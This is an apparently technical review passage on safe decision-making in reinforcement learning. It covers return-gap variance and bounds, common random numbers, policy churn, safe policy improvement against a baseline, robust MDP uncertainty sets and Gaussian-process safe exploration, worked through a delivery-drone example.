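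The loss can also be in the tail. If we add 0.1 to every inland return in the ten-wind example, the inland route has a mean of 5.1, against 5 for the coast, and a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ of 4.1, against −4. A controller that maximises the mean flies inland, but a slight error sends it along the coast, which lowers the mean return by 0.1 and the average over the worst fifth of outcomes by 8.1. A controller that maximises CVaR would need a much larger error to make the same mistake.

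Kaya and colleagues prove that an agent picks the best action once every mean is accurate to within half the smallest gap. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because only errors in the differences between means can change the ranking. For example, an agent that overestimates both routes by 5 still ranks them correctly.

### The spread of the gap and the error in its mean

Let $D = Z_a - Z_b$ be the return gap between the preferred action $a$ and an alternative $b$. Its variance is

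$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(Z_a) + \text{Var}(Z_b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Z_a, Z_b).$$

$\text{Var}(D)$ measures how much the gap $D$ varies from one occasion to the next, and more data doesn't reduce it. But the standard error of the estimated mean gap, which is $\sqrt{\text{Var}(D)/n}$ for $n$ independent paired runs, shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, so the preferred action does worse 46% of the time. After 10,000 paired runs, the standard error is 0.1 and the estimated mean will be about ten standard errors above zero, so a controller that maximises the mean has no reason to doubt its choice. After 25 runs, the standard error is 2, and the estimated mean would be negative about 31% of the time, which would lead the controller to choose the wrong action. The choice is brittle only in the second case, even though the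 gap varies equally in both.

A monitor that stops the drone whenever the gap variance is high would therefore stop it in many situations where the better action is clear. A monitor that relies on the standard error could fail to stop the drone when the ranking is wrong, because the standard error covers only sampling error. A biased simulator or neural network can give the wrong ranking with a tiny standard error.

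### How often the preferred action does worse

In their March 2026 paper, Kaya and colleagues use the gap variance to limit how often the preferred action fails to do better. If the gap has a positive mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$P(D \le 0) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}.$$

To see why, take any $t > 0$. Whenever $D \le 0$, the quantity $(\mu - D + t)^2$ is at least $(\mu + t)^2$. Its mean is $\sigma^2 + t^2$, so the probability that $D \le 0$ is at most $(\sigma^2 + t^2)/(\mu + t)^2$. Setting $t = \sigma^2/\mu$ minimizes this ratio and gives the bound.

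The mean gap has to be positive. If the gap is always −1, the formula gives 0, although the "preferred" action does worse every time.

The bound is usually loose, as a comparison with a normally distributed gap shows:

| Mean gap divided by its standard deviation | Bound on $P(D \le 0)$ | Probability if the gap is normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |

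The mean and variance alone can't give a tighter bound, because some distributions reach this one exactly. For example, the gap can be 0 with probability equal to the bound and otherwise take a single positive value.

Kaya and colleagues checked the bound in a windy gridworld by comparing it with the frequency in simulated runs. The frequency never exceeded the bound. They plotted the ratio of the two but gave no typical value for how loose the bound was. They also calculated the bound from both simulated and learned moments, to separate the looseness of the inequality from errors in the learned values.

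The bound depends heavily on the covariance. If both returns have a variance of 1, the mean gap is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.95, the bound is 29%. Treating the returns as independent raises it to 89%. A designer with a simulator that can replay chance events can instead count how often the preferred action does worse.

### Ranking actions under the same random draws

The covariance also determines how many simulations it takes to rank two actions. Comparing actions under identical random draws is called common random numbers, a technique that long predates the work on joint returns.

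Suppose both returns have a variance of 1, the mean gap between them is 0.1, and their correlation under shared draws is 0.95. The variance of the gap is then $2 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.1$. The 95% error margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.1/n}$, which shrinks to the size of the mean gap at about 39 paired runs. With separate draws, the variance of the gap is 2, so the same margin takes about 770 runs per action.

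With 39 runs of each action, the estimate ranks the actions correctly about 98% of the time with shared draws and 67% of the time without them. Even with shared draws, the margin of error equals the gap, so the estimate would fall short of statistical significance about half the time. To detect the gap with 80% probability, a designer needs about 79 pairs of runs with shared draws, or 1,570 runs per action with separate draws.

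The mean gap is the same under every coupling, so a designer who only wants to rank actions by their means can use whichever coupling gives the smallest variance, even if it is unrealistic. Estimating the gap variance itself, or the probability of superiority, requires a simulator that reproduces the real coupling.

Common random numbers reduce the gap variance by a fraction

$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(Z_a, Z_b)}{\text{Var}(Z_a) + \text{Var}(Z_b)}.$$

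Pairing can save few runs even when the two returns are sizeably correlated, if one varies much more than the other. When the same winds are bad for both of the drone's routes, the returns have a correlation of 0.61. But the coastal return has a variance of 30.6 and the inland return a variance of 1, so pairing lowers the variance of the gap only from 31.6 to 24.8. Detecting a mean gap of 0.1 would then take about 9,500 pairs, compared with 12,100 separate runs per route.

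If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison noisier. In Sinclair and colleagues' sailing example, the wind that slows one route speeds up the other, so using the same wind for both doubles the variance of the difference. Pairing stops helping when the two runs no longer use matching draws, or when they soon reach states where the same draws have unrelated effects. Pairing tends to help less with CVaR, because each action's CVaR averages its own worst runs, which may come from different draws.

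*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) uses the method to compare traffic controllers on the same simulated scenarios. A controller trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm) cut mean travel cost by 187 hours, or 5.3%, relative to one benchmark. Across three training runs, the 95% interval was 180.6 to 193.3 hours.

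Two other benchmark rules differed by only 0.9 hours, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.1 across the scenarios. More simulations could reverse their ranking, but the choice between them isn't brittle with respect to the mean, because picking the wrong rule would worsen it by a few hours out of roughly 3,500.

An interval across scenarios describes how precisely the study compared two particular policies, while an interval across training runs shows whether the training method would produce the advantage again.

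### Decisions made many times a second

When a drone picks a heading every millisecond, each choice barely matters. Wiltzer and colleagues studied how this affects return estimates for an agent that holds an action for a time $h$ and then follows its usual policy. As $h$ shrinks, the difference between two actions' mean returns shrinks in proportion to $h$, but the distance between their return distributions can shrink more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$. This is because random shocks have a much larger effect than a steady push over short times.

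In one of their examples, an agent collects rewards equal to its position on a line for 10 time units. Action 0 keeps it still. Action 1 pushes it forward at an average speed of 10, with random jitter. If the agent takes action 1 for a time $h$ and then stays still, its return exceeds that of never moving by about $100h$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $10\sqrt{h}$:

| Time step $h$ | Mean gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Runs until the 95% margin equals the gap |
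|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 384 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 38,400 |

At the shortest step, no single choice changes the mean return by more than 0.0001, so each one is easy to get wrong. But the mistakes add up. An agent that always picks action 1 has a mean return of 500, while one that always picks action 0 has a mean return of 0.

Dividing the mean gap by $h$, an idea Leemon Baird introduced in 1993, keeps it at a constant size as $h$ shrinks. However, dividing the whole gap by $h$ makes its standard deviation grow without limit. Dividing by $\sqrt{h}$ keeps the standard deviation steady but makes the mean shrink, so no single scale keeps both steady.

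To apply this to return distributions, Wiltzer and colleagues needed a distribution for the difference between taking an action for time $h$ and following the policy throughout. They call this random difference the superiority. Because ordinary data determine only the two marginals, they chose a coupling using two axioms:

- The superiority must be the difference between the two returns under some coupling of their distributions.
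- If the policy would take the action for the whole of time $h$ anyway, the superiority must not be random.

The second axiom rules out treating the returns as independent, because the difference between two independent copies of the same random return varies even though the agent's behaviour is identical. When the two distributions are the same, the axioms allow only one coupling, in which the returns are always equal. Wiltzer and colleagues extend this to different distributions by matching percentiles, so the 10th percentile of one return goes with the 10th percentile of the other. This coupling gives the difference the smallest possible variance.

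Matching percentiles is a convention, not a measured fact about the environment. For two fair coins, it always gives a difference of 0, even if the coins have opposite payoffs that differ by 1 on every toss. A designer therefore needs evidence that the real returns move together in this way before using the superiority distribution to estimate how often an action does worse or how much harm it causes.

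Wiltzer and colleagues state that CVaR ranks actions the same way whether one applies it to their returns or to their superiorities. Their proof averages the differences at the lowest percentiles of the returns, which are not always the lowest differences. Suppose the policy's own action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability and an alternative always returns 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the alternative's return has the higher CVaR, 1 against 0. But its superiority is 1 at the low percentiles and −9 at the high ones, so the CVaR of its superiority is −9, against 0 for the policy's own action, and the ranking reverses. A program that sorts the differences before averaging them could therefore choose a different action from one that keeps the percentiles in order.

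Wiltzer and colleagues tested their method on a simulated trader who decides when to exercise an option, using ten price models and ten random seeds. They used separate price data for training and evaluation. Among agents that maximise the mean, the version that divides by $\sqrt{h}$ beat all four competitors at every decision frequency except the two lowest, where it came close to the best. With CVaR as the objective, it beat a standard distributional agent at 35 decisions per unit of time. They report the returns in graphs, not tables.

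At the start, exercising the option pays nothing and ends the run, so waiting is better. The new agent's distributions for the two actions were clearly separate, while the standard agent's were hard to tell apart. The improvement came from representing small differences on a suitable scale and required no joint data.

### Choices that training reverses

A single training update can also change an agent's choices. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that one update to DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, typically changed its preferred action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, the median answer was 1,000.

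Small gaps between action values partly explain churn. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a learning rule that widens the gaps, and it fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. It did not come mainly from actions that have the same effect, and it persisted when they held the training data fixed.

Churn does not measure brittleness. Late in training, about 5% of preferred actions still changed at every update, although performance had levelled off, and in Pong the agent was arguably playing perfectly. Most of those changes must have done little harm to performance. Churn also helped during training, because it led the agent to try different actions. In most of the games, performance collapsed when Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random exploration.

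Finding harmful reversals requires measuring the return after the change. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) do this with a method from a 2023 paper by Rahn and colleagues on noisy return landscapes. They update one policy separately on many random batches of data and record the return of each updated policy. A wide spread in these returns means that the next update could badly damage the policy. Rahn and colleagues found that rejecting updates with a bad lower tail of returns made catastrophic failures less frequent.

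Jabs and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy. They trained a network to predict the distribution of returns and penalised kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to a distribution's spread. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after an update for four simulated walking and running robots, averaged over ten seeds:

| Robot | PPO | Rejecting updates with a bad tail | Return distribution only | Return distribution with kurtosis penalty |
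|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The penalty cut the standard deviation by 75% for Walker2D but raised it by 56% for HalfCheetah. Learning the return distribution without a penalty made Walker2D less stable than ordinary PPO. Standard deviation also counts unusually good updates, so these figures don't show how many disastrous updates the penalty prevented. Another version subtracts a multiple of the skewness. As printed, its formula rewards negative skewness, which usually means a long tail of bad outcomes, so it would need to be changed before being used for safety.

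Other work perturbs the policy directly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) adds random noise to 64 copies of a trained network and measures how much noise makes half of them fail at the task. Policies trained by evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing random variations of it, tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO's, depending on how the paper defined failure. The measure excludes policies that hadn't solved the task before noise was added, which were 27% of the PPO policies saved during the last five tasks.

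A policy's return can be extremely sensitive to changes in the policy's parameters. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that in some problems the return varies so irregularly with these parameters that it has no gradient for a learning algorithm to follow.

Waiting for better estimates can reduce needless reversals. In a small maze, *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) found that PPO changed its policy based on poor early estimates, then avoided the places where it could have corrected them. Around the 80th round of training, it lost much of what it had learned. The paper's proposed method keeps the policy fixed until the value estimates settle, which took 30 rounds for the first policy.

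Another way is to make the policy respond gradually to changes in the estimated values. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that pick each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the first of two actions has an estimated value 0.1 higher than the second, and an error makes it 0.1 lower instead. An agent that always picks the action with the higher estimate switches to the second action. At a temperature of 1, the probability of picking the first action falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

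Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature where two value networks disagree. On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the difference between separately trained policies by about two orders of magnitude with little or no loss of return at suitable settings.

Such a policy is consistent but can still be unsafe. If the drone's two routes have nearly equal means, it flies along the dangerous coast almost half the time in every training run. Making the choice less sensitive to error helps only if the values being compared already account for the bad outcomes.

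### Correlation maps as warnings

The Pong correlation maps in Kaya and colleagues' 2025 paper may offer a quicker way to find critical states, but neither that paper nor the March 2026 one tests whether these correlation patterns predict lost points.

Correlation alone is a doubtful warning signal because it ignores the gap between the actions' mean returns. In the earlier example of an agent on a windy line, the two landing places are perfectly correlated but always 2 apart, so the choice matters every time if the reward is the agent's position. After a winning shot in Pong, the choice doesn't matter at all, but the returns are also perfectly correlated, so the correlation maps would look the same.

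Low correlation is ambiguous too. When the ball is moving away, different paddle moves lead to slightly different states. If the model gives different states independent randomness, the returns can look uncorrelated even though the agent has plenty of time to recover from any move.

A simulator makes it possible to test the maps properly. The tester would replace the agent's action with an alternative in many different states, let the usual policy continue from each, and record the loss. The maps would be useful if they predicted large losses in new games better than the estimated mean gap does.

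Even a good detector could raise many false alarms, because critical states are rare. If 1% of states are critical, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary states, only about 15% of its alarms are correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm makes the drone slow down briefly, but not if it makes the drone land.

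## Shared uncertainty about what actions are worth

Errors in the estimated returns of different actions often have a common cause. Suppose a delivery company has bought a batch of batteries and doesn't know whether they hold a full charge. If they don't, every long route will earn less than expected. The company's beliefs about the routes' mean returns are therefore correlated, even if the winds on different routes are independent.

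Unlike a gust, weak batteries stay weak from one flight to the next, so the company can learn about them from ordinary flights.

### How one unknown fact changes a decision

Correlated beliefs don't matter to an agent that chooses once and maximises its mean return. Suppose the batteries are equally likely to be good or weak. The company's old policy has a mean return of 10 with good batteries and 2 with weak ones, and a new policy has a mean return of 11 with good batteries and 3 with weak ones. The old policy therefore averages 6 and the new one 7, and correlation between the company's beliefs about them doesn't change either average.

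The link matters if the agent will choose again after seeing a result. Suppose the drone has ten deliveries to make and can choose among three actions each time:

| Action | Return with good batteries | Return with weak batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Short hop | 5 | 4 |
| Long route | 11 | −50 |
| Sheltered route | 8 | 8 |

Ten sheltered flights earn 80. If the drone starts with a short hop, its return shows whether the batteries are good, and the drone can then take the long route or the sheltered one for the other nine deliveries. This plan earns $4.5 + 9 \times 9.5 = 90$ on average. The hop always earns less than the sheltered route, so it is worth flying only for what it reveals about the long route. An agent with separate beliefs about each action would never start with the hop, because it would expect the sheltered route to remain its best choice afterward, for a total of only 76.5.

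The link also matters if the company has to guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the old one.

### Safe improvement on an existing policy

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, treat this guarantee as an optimisation problem. Let $\rho(\pi, \xi)$ be the mean return of policy $\pi$ if the true transition probabilities are $\xi$, and let $\Xi$ be the set of all models that the data leave open. With $\pi_B$ as the existing policy, or baseline, they look for the policy that achieves

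$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \big(\rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_B, \xi)\big).$$

The same model $\xi$ applies to both policies. The baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the true model is in $\Xi$, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

For the company's two policies, the calculation is short:

| | Good batteries | Weak batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10 | 2 |
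| New policy | 11 | 3 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 in both worlds, so the company should adopt it. A common alternative test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the old policy's best case. The new policy's worst case is 3 and the old policy's best case is 10, so the test rejects the change. It would also reject the old policy as a replacement for itself, because that policy's worst case is 2 and its best is 10. The test fails because it assumes weak batteries for one policy and good batteries for the other.

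Maximising the worst case while ignoring the baseline can also go wrong. A policy that always earns 3 has a better worst case than the old policy, but if the batteries are good, it would earn the company 7 less per delivery.

The guarantee depends on $\Xi$ containing the truth. Suppose the new policy also relies on a radio that might not work in the hills, so the policy could earn only 3 even with good batteries. A company that overlooked the radio would expect to gain 1 and could lose 7.

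### How much data the guarantee needs

Petrik and colleagues build $\Xi$ by limiting how far the true probabilities can be from the estimated ones. If a log contains $N$ observations of an action in a state, the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This holds for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

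With 100 states, 10 actions and 95% confidence, getting $e$ down to 0.1 takes about 16,000 observations of each action in each state, or 16 million in total. Knowing which unknowns the actions share can greatly reduce that number. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent buys and sells electricity with a battery. The physics of the battery is known and the agent's actions don't affect how the price moves, so the only unknown probabilities are those of moving among ten price levels. By the same formula, estimating them takes about 24,000 observations.

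The optimisation is NP-hard because a single model, chosen to minimise the new policy's advantage over the baseline, must apply to both policies even though they visit different states. It becomes tractable when the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the estimated probabilities for the baseline's own actions as exact, because most of the data usually come from running the baseline. This can break the guarantee. If the baseline's estimated return is 10 but its true return is 12, a new policy that is certain to return 11 would be accepted even though it is worse.

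In experiments on a simulated website with few observations, the approximation improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did. Simply optimising the estimated model could give a policy much worse than the baseline. In the electricity problem, the approximation had the best average result over five runs in most cases.

The best policy may have to randomise. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline earns 2 in the first possible world and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 in both. Each improves on the baseline in only one world, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between the two alternatives with a fair coin gains 0.5 on average over the baseline in either world.

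### Later work on safe improvement

A simpler approach departs from the old policy only where there is enough data. The best-known example is SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), in each state it keeps the old policy's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the log, and reassigns only the remaining probability. The minimum number of occurrences depends on the confidence required and how much loss the designer will tolerate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a formal guarantee still requires substantial data for every state and action.

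For neural networks, *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng et al., 2022) compares pessimism about a policy's return with pessimism about its improvement over the policy that generated the data. Pessimism about return leads to a safe improvement only if the designer tunes the algorithm well. Under the paper's assumptions, pessimism about improvement does so for every nonnegative value of the main tuning parameter, because the learner can always choose the existing policy, whose improvement over itself is 0. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj et al., 2023) applies the idea to learned models of the environment, with an objective of the same form as Petrik and colleagues'. It proves that the learned policy is no worse than the reference policy for a range of settings known in advance.

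These methods learn from a fixed log, but Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend the theory to agents that keep collecting data. They prove that performance never falls if each update stays within a certain neighbourhood of the current policy, and their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

Logged data can also be misleading if past decisions relied on information that wasn't recorded. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the best rule for a designer who wants the highest guaranteed improvement over a baseline in this case. The rule keeps the baseline action whenever the range of possible effects of switching includes zero. Each possible effect must be calculated by comparing both options in the same world. In the battery example, the effect of switching is 1 in both worlds, so the rule switches. Subtracting the two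 policies' separate ranges would instead give a range from −7 to 9, which includes zero, so the rule would wrongly keep the old policy.

Control engineers have a similar problem with regret, which they often measure against an ideal controller that knows future disturbances. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) shows that if this ideal controller is designed for the expected system and the real one differs, the measured regret may understate the loss in performance. A controller designed against a baseline that changes with the system had consistently lower regret when measured against that same baseline, especially when the system was far from the expected one.

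It is harder still to minimise a policy's largest regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy for whichever model is true. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula about polynomials holds for all real numbers.

### Uncertainty sets that link actions

Robust Markov decision processes guard against errors in the transition probabilities by maximising the worst-case mean return over an uncertainty set of possible models. Researchers describe the worst case as the move of an imaginary opponent called nature. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) construct the set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy's true mean return is then at least as high as the calculated worst case, with the same confidence.

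In the simplest sets, called (s,a)-rectangular, nature can choose the worst probabilities separately for each action in each state. In s-rectangular sets, nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked.

Suppose two actions are each worth 1, and nature can remove a total of 1 from them. Either action alone guarantees nothing, since nature can remove its whole value. But if the agent picks the first action with probability $p$, and nature removes $x$ from the first and $y$ from the second, the mean return is

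$$p(1-x) + (1-p)(1-y) = 1 - px - (1-p)y.$$

In the worst case, nature takes everything from the action the agent is more likely to pick, which leaves an average of $1 - \max(p, 1-p)$. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an average of 0.5. If nature could remove 1 from each action separately, no mixture would guarantee more than 0.

Randomising can't raise CVaR above that of the best single action when the return distributions are known. It helps here because they are unknown and are fixed before the agent tosses the coin. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explicitly assumes that the environment's choice can depend on the agent's probabilities but not on the action drawn. If a thief watches the drone leave before deciding which route to ambush, the assumption fails and the guarantee falls to 0. The 0.5 is also only an average. If the worst case reduces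 one action's return to 0, the agent gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets with this kind of shared budget. If $p_a$ is the true distribution of next states after action $a$, $\bar p_a$ is the estimate and $d_a$ measures the difference between them, the set contains every model with

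$$\sum_a d_a(p_a, \bar p_a) \le \kappa.$$

When actions share one uncertainty set, a large error for one action leaves less room for errors in the others. Ho and colleagues note that shared sets make the controller less conservative than separate sets do, and typically improve its performance. Their algorithms solve these problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary Markov decision process.

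*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains when randomising is necessary. If the uncertainty sets for different actions are separate, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If they are linked, the agent may need to mix several actions, but never more than one plus the number of independent ways in which the state's probabilities can vary. For example, mixing two actions is enough when a single unknown number, such as battery strength, shifts all the actions' probabilities along a straight line.

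### Unknowns that link states

Weak batteries affect the whole journey, so the uncertainty also links different states. Suppose a fault could reduce the drone's return by 1 point on any one of ten legs, but by no more than 1 point in total. An uncertainty set that treats states separately allows a 1-point loss on every leg, so the calculated worst-case return is 9 points too low.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists common sources of such links, including physical parameters that affect many states and confidence regions estimated jointly for all the probabilities. For sets that link states, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show that (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets are the only tractable kinds if the rewards can be anything. Special cases can be easier, and Kumar, Gupta and colleagues developed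 the first algorithms for evaluating a policy under one class of sets that link states in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

A designer who isn't sure about a link can leave it out. This enlarges the uncertainty set, so any worst-case guarantee calculated from that set remains valid, although the controller may be too cautious. Assuming a link that doesn't exist is more dangerous. If a designer believes that nature can remove only 1 in total when it can remove 1 from each action, the designer will calculate a guaranteed average of 0.5 for the equal mixture when the true value is 0.

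### Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

So far the set of possible models has been fixed. An agent that can run new trials can shrink it, but some trials may be dangerous. Safe exploration methods use results from actions known to be safe to decide which similar actions are safe enough to try.

Most of these methods use a Gaussian process, which represents beliefs about an unknown function. The function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, and their correlation falls as the points get further apart. A parameter called the length scale determines how quickly the correlation falls.

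Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of the drone's controller. The safety margin is the drone's distance from a wall beyond the minimum allowed, and its average must not be negative. Before any tests, the engineer believes that the average margin at each setting has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Many flights with setting A, which the engineer already knows to be safe, then show that its average margin is 1.5. If setting B has correlation $\rho$ with A, the updated belief about B has

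$$\text{mean } 1 + 0.5\rho \quad\text{and standard deviation } \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries a setting only if a lower confidence bound clears the safety limit. The table uses the mean minus two standard deviations as the bound and a common formula for the correlation, the Matérn kernel with parameter 3/2:

| Distance from A, in length scales | Correlation with A | Mean margin | Lower bound | Probability that the average margin is negative |
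|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.87 | less than 0.0001% |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.42 | 0.36 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.30 | −0.31 | 5% |
| Very far | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 16% |

The algorithm can now try settings up to 0.4 length scales away. If those settings are safe, their results narrow the bounds on settings further out, and the safe region grows step by step.

The table also shows the damage a wrong correlation can do. If the engineer sets the length scale four times too long, the program treats a setting 0.8 true length scales away as if it were 0.2 away. It calculates a lower bound of 0.87 and tries the setting. The risk is less than one in a million under the program's model but is actually about 5%.

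The bound applies only to the average margin across flights. If the margin varies between flights with a standard deviation of 0.5, a setting with an average margin of exactly 0.87 still has a negative margin on about 4% of flights.

### What the safety guarantees assume

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review 110 papers that tuned controllers on real hardware. They note that SafeOpt's guarantee requires a known safe setting to start from and measurement noise without heavy tails. The unknown function must also be smooth in a precise sense that matches the chosen kernel, with a known limit on its complexity.

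In theory, these assumptions determine how wide the confidence bounds must be, but the resulting bounds are often so wide that most practical applications use two or three standard deviations instead. Stenger and colleagues point out that this shortcut often invalidates the guarantee, although it may still make the algorithm usefully cautious. Many studies also fix the length scale in advance, and it isn't always clear how to choose one for an unknown function.

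Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, a rotating drive, a pendulum and legged robots. The review's section on safe methods doesn't report how often these experiments broke their safety limits, but it mentions a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by a badly specified Gaussian process. Related methods for "constrained" optimisation allow violations during tuning and require only that the final controller meet the limits, so a claim that a method is "safe" needs checking.

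One successor, LoSBO, replaces the probabilistic bounds with a limit on how quickly the function can change. Suppose a measurement of A's average margin gives 1.5 with an error of at most 0.1, and the average can't change by more than 2 per unit of the setting. Then every setting within 0.7 units of A is safe. The engineer doesn't have to choose a correlation, but does have to know the limit. If the margin can really change by 4 per unit, only settings within 0.35 units are certain to be safe.

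Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, address the assumption about noise by estimating noise bounds from samples. They prove a high-probability safety guarantee that also covers heavy-tailed noise whose size varies between settings. They tested the method on artificial problems and a simulated robot arm.

A different safeguard is to fall back on an established action when the new one looks doubtful. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adds this fallback to SafeOpt, using the standard of care as the established action. In its experiments, which include film ratings, the method kept violations below the permitted rate, while ordinary optimisation far exceeded it. Only a few of the cases the algorithm flagged as possible violations were real. Raising the tolerance made the algorithm fall back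 less often and find better actions.

### Joint predictions and exploration

Correlated beliefs can still save an agent from wasting trials when exploring is not dangerous. Thompson sampling, a widely used exploration method, draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that is best in that world. If the agent's beliefs about the batteries are correlated, the new policy is better in every draw, so the agent always picks it. With separate beliefs, a quarter of the draws combine a return of 10 for the old policy with 3 for the new one, and the agent picks the old policy even though it is worse in both of the worlds that are actually possible.

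*From Predictions to Decisions* proves that Thompson sampling is close to optimal in bandit problems if the agent's joint predictions are accurate. It also shows that accurate marginal predictions are not enough when the agent chooses a combination of actions. Suppose a website recommends two films to a visitor who likes either only thrillers or only comedies, with equal probability. Each film has a 50% chance of pleasing the visitor. Two thrillers also have a 50% chance of including a film the visitor likes, but a thriller and a comedy are certain to include one.

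Ordinary neural networks output only marginal predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this limitation with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each answer a probability of 50% because people disagree about the drawing, or because it was trained on too few drawings to predict what people would say. Joint predictions for two random people distinguish these cases. The probability that both say "rabbit" is 25% if people disagree independently, and 50% if everyone would give the same answer but the network hasn't learned which.

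The networks in that paper take an extra random input. Keeping this input fixed while varying the drawing gives one consistent set of answers, and repeating this with new random inputs gives a joint prediction. A group of separately trained networks works the same way, with the random input selecting one member. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses epistemic neural networks in reinforcement learning agents. Because large groups of separate networks take too much computing power, *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) applies epistemic neural networks to GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step.

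Successor Uncertainties, which David Janz and colleagues proposed in 2019, derives the correlations from the structure of the task. The agent describes each action by a list of features $\psi$ that it expects to encounter afterwards, and it is uncertain about a shared list of reward weights $w$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of its beliefs about $w$, then

$$\text{Cov}\big(Q(x), Q(y)\big) = \psi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \psi(y),$$

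where $Q(x)$ is the mean return of state-action pair $x$. Two actions that lead to similar places therefore have strongly correlated estimates. The formula resembles the dot products that Kaya and colleagues' networks use for the covariance of returns, but $\Sigma$ shrinks as the agent collects data, while the covariance of returns doesn't.

If the assumed correlation is wrong, the agent may stop exploring too early. Suppose it believes that two coins have the same probability of giving a reward of 1, either 0.9 or 0.1, and a third coin is known to give 1 half the time. After enough failures with the first coin, the agent stops trying both and chooses the third. If the first two coins' probabilities are independent, there is a 50% chance that the second coin's probability is 0.9, and the agent may never find out.

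## Testing a claim of safer control

A controller can have an accurate model of how its actions' returns vary together and still crash as often as before. It can also crash less often for an unrelated reason, such as better tuning. To support a claim that joint returns made control safer, researchers need several kinds of evidence, in roughly this order:

| Evidence | How to get it | What it leaves open |
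|---|---|---|
| The model recovers the joint distribution | Compare its predictions with paired simulations | Whether any decision depends on it |
| Decisions change | Count how often the controller acts differently from one that uses only marginals | Whether the new decisions are better |
| Bad outcomes become rarer or milder | Run both controllers and compare a measure chosen in advance | What caused the improvement |
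| The dependence caused the improvement | Remove the dependence and keep everything else the same | Whether the simulator's coupling is right |
| The improvement survives a wrong coupling | Change the coupling but not the single-action probabilities | Whether the simulator is right in other ways |
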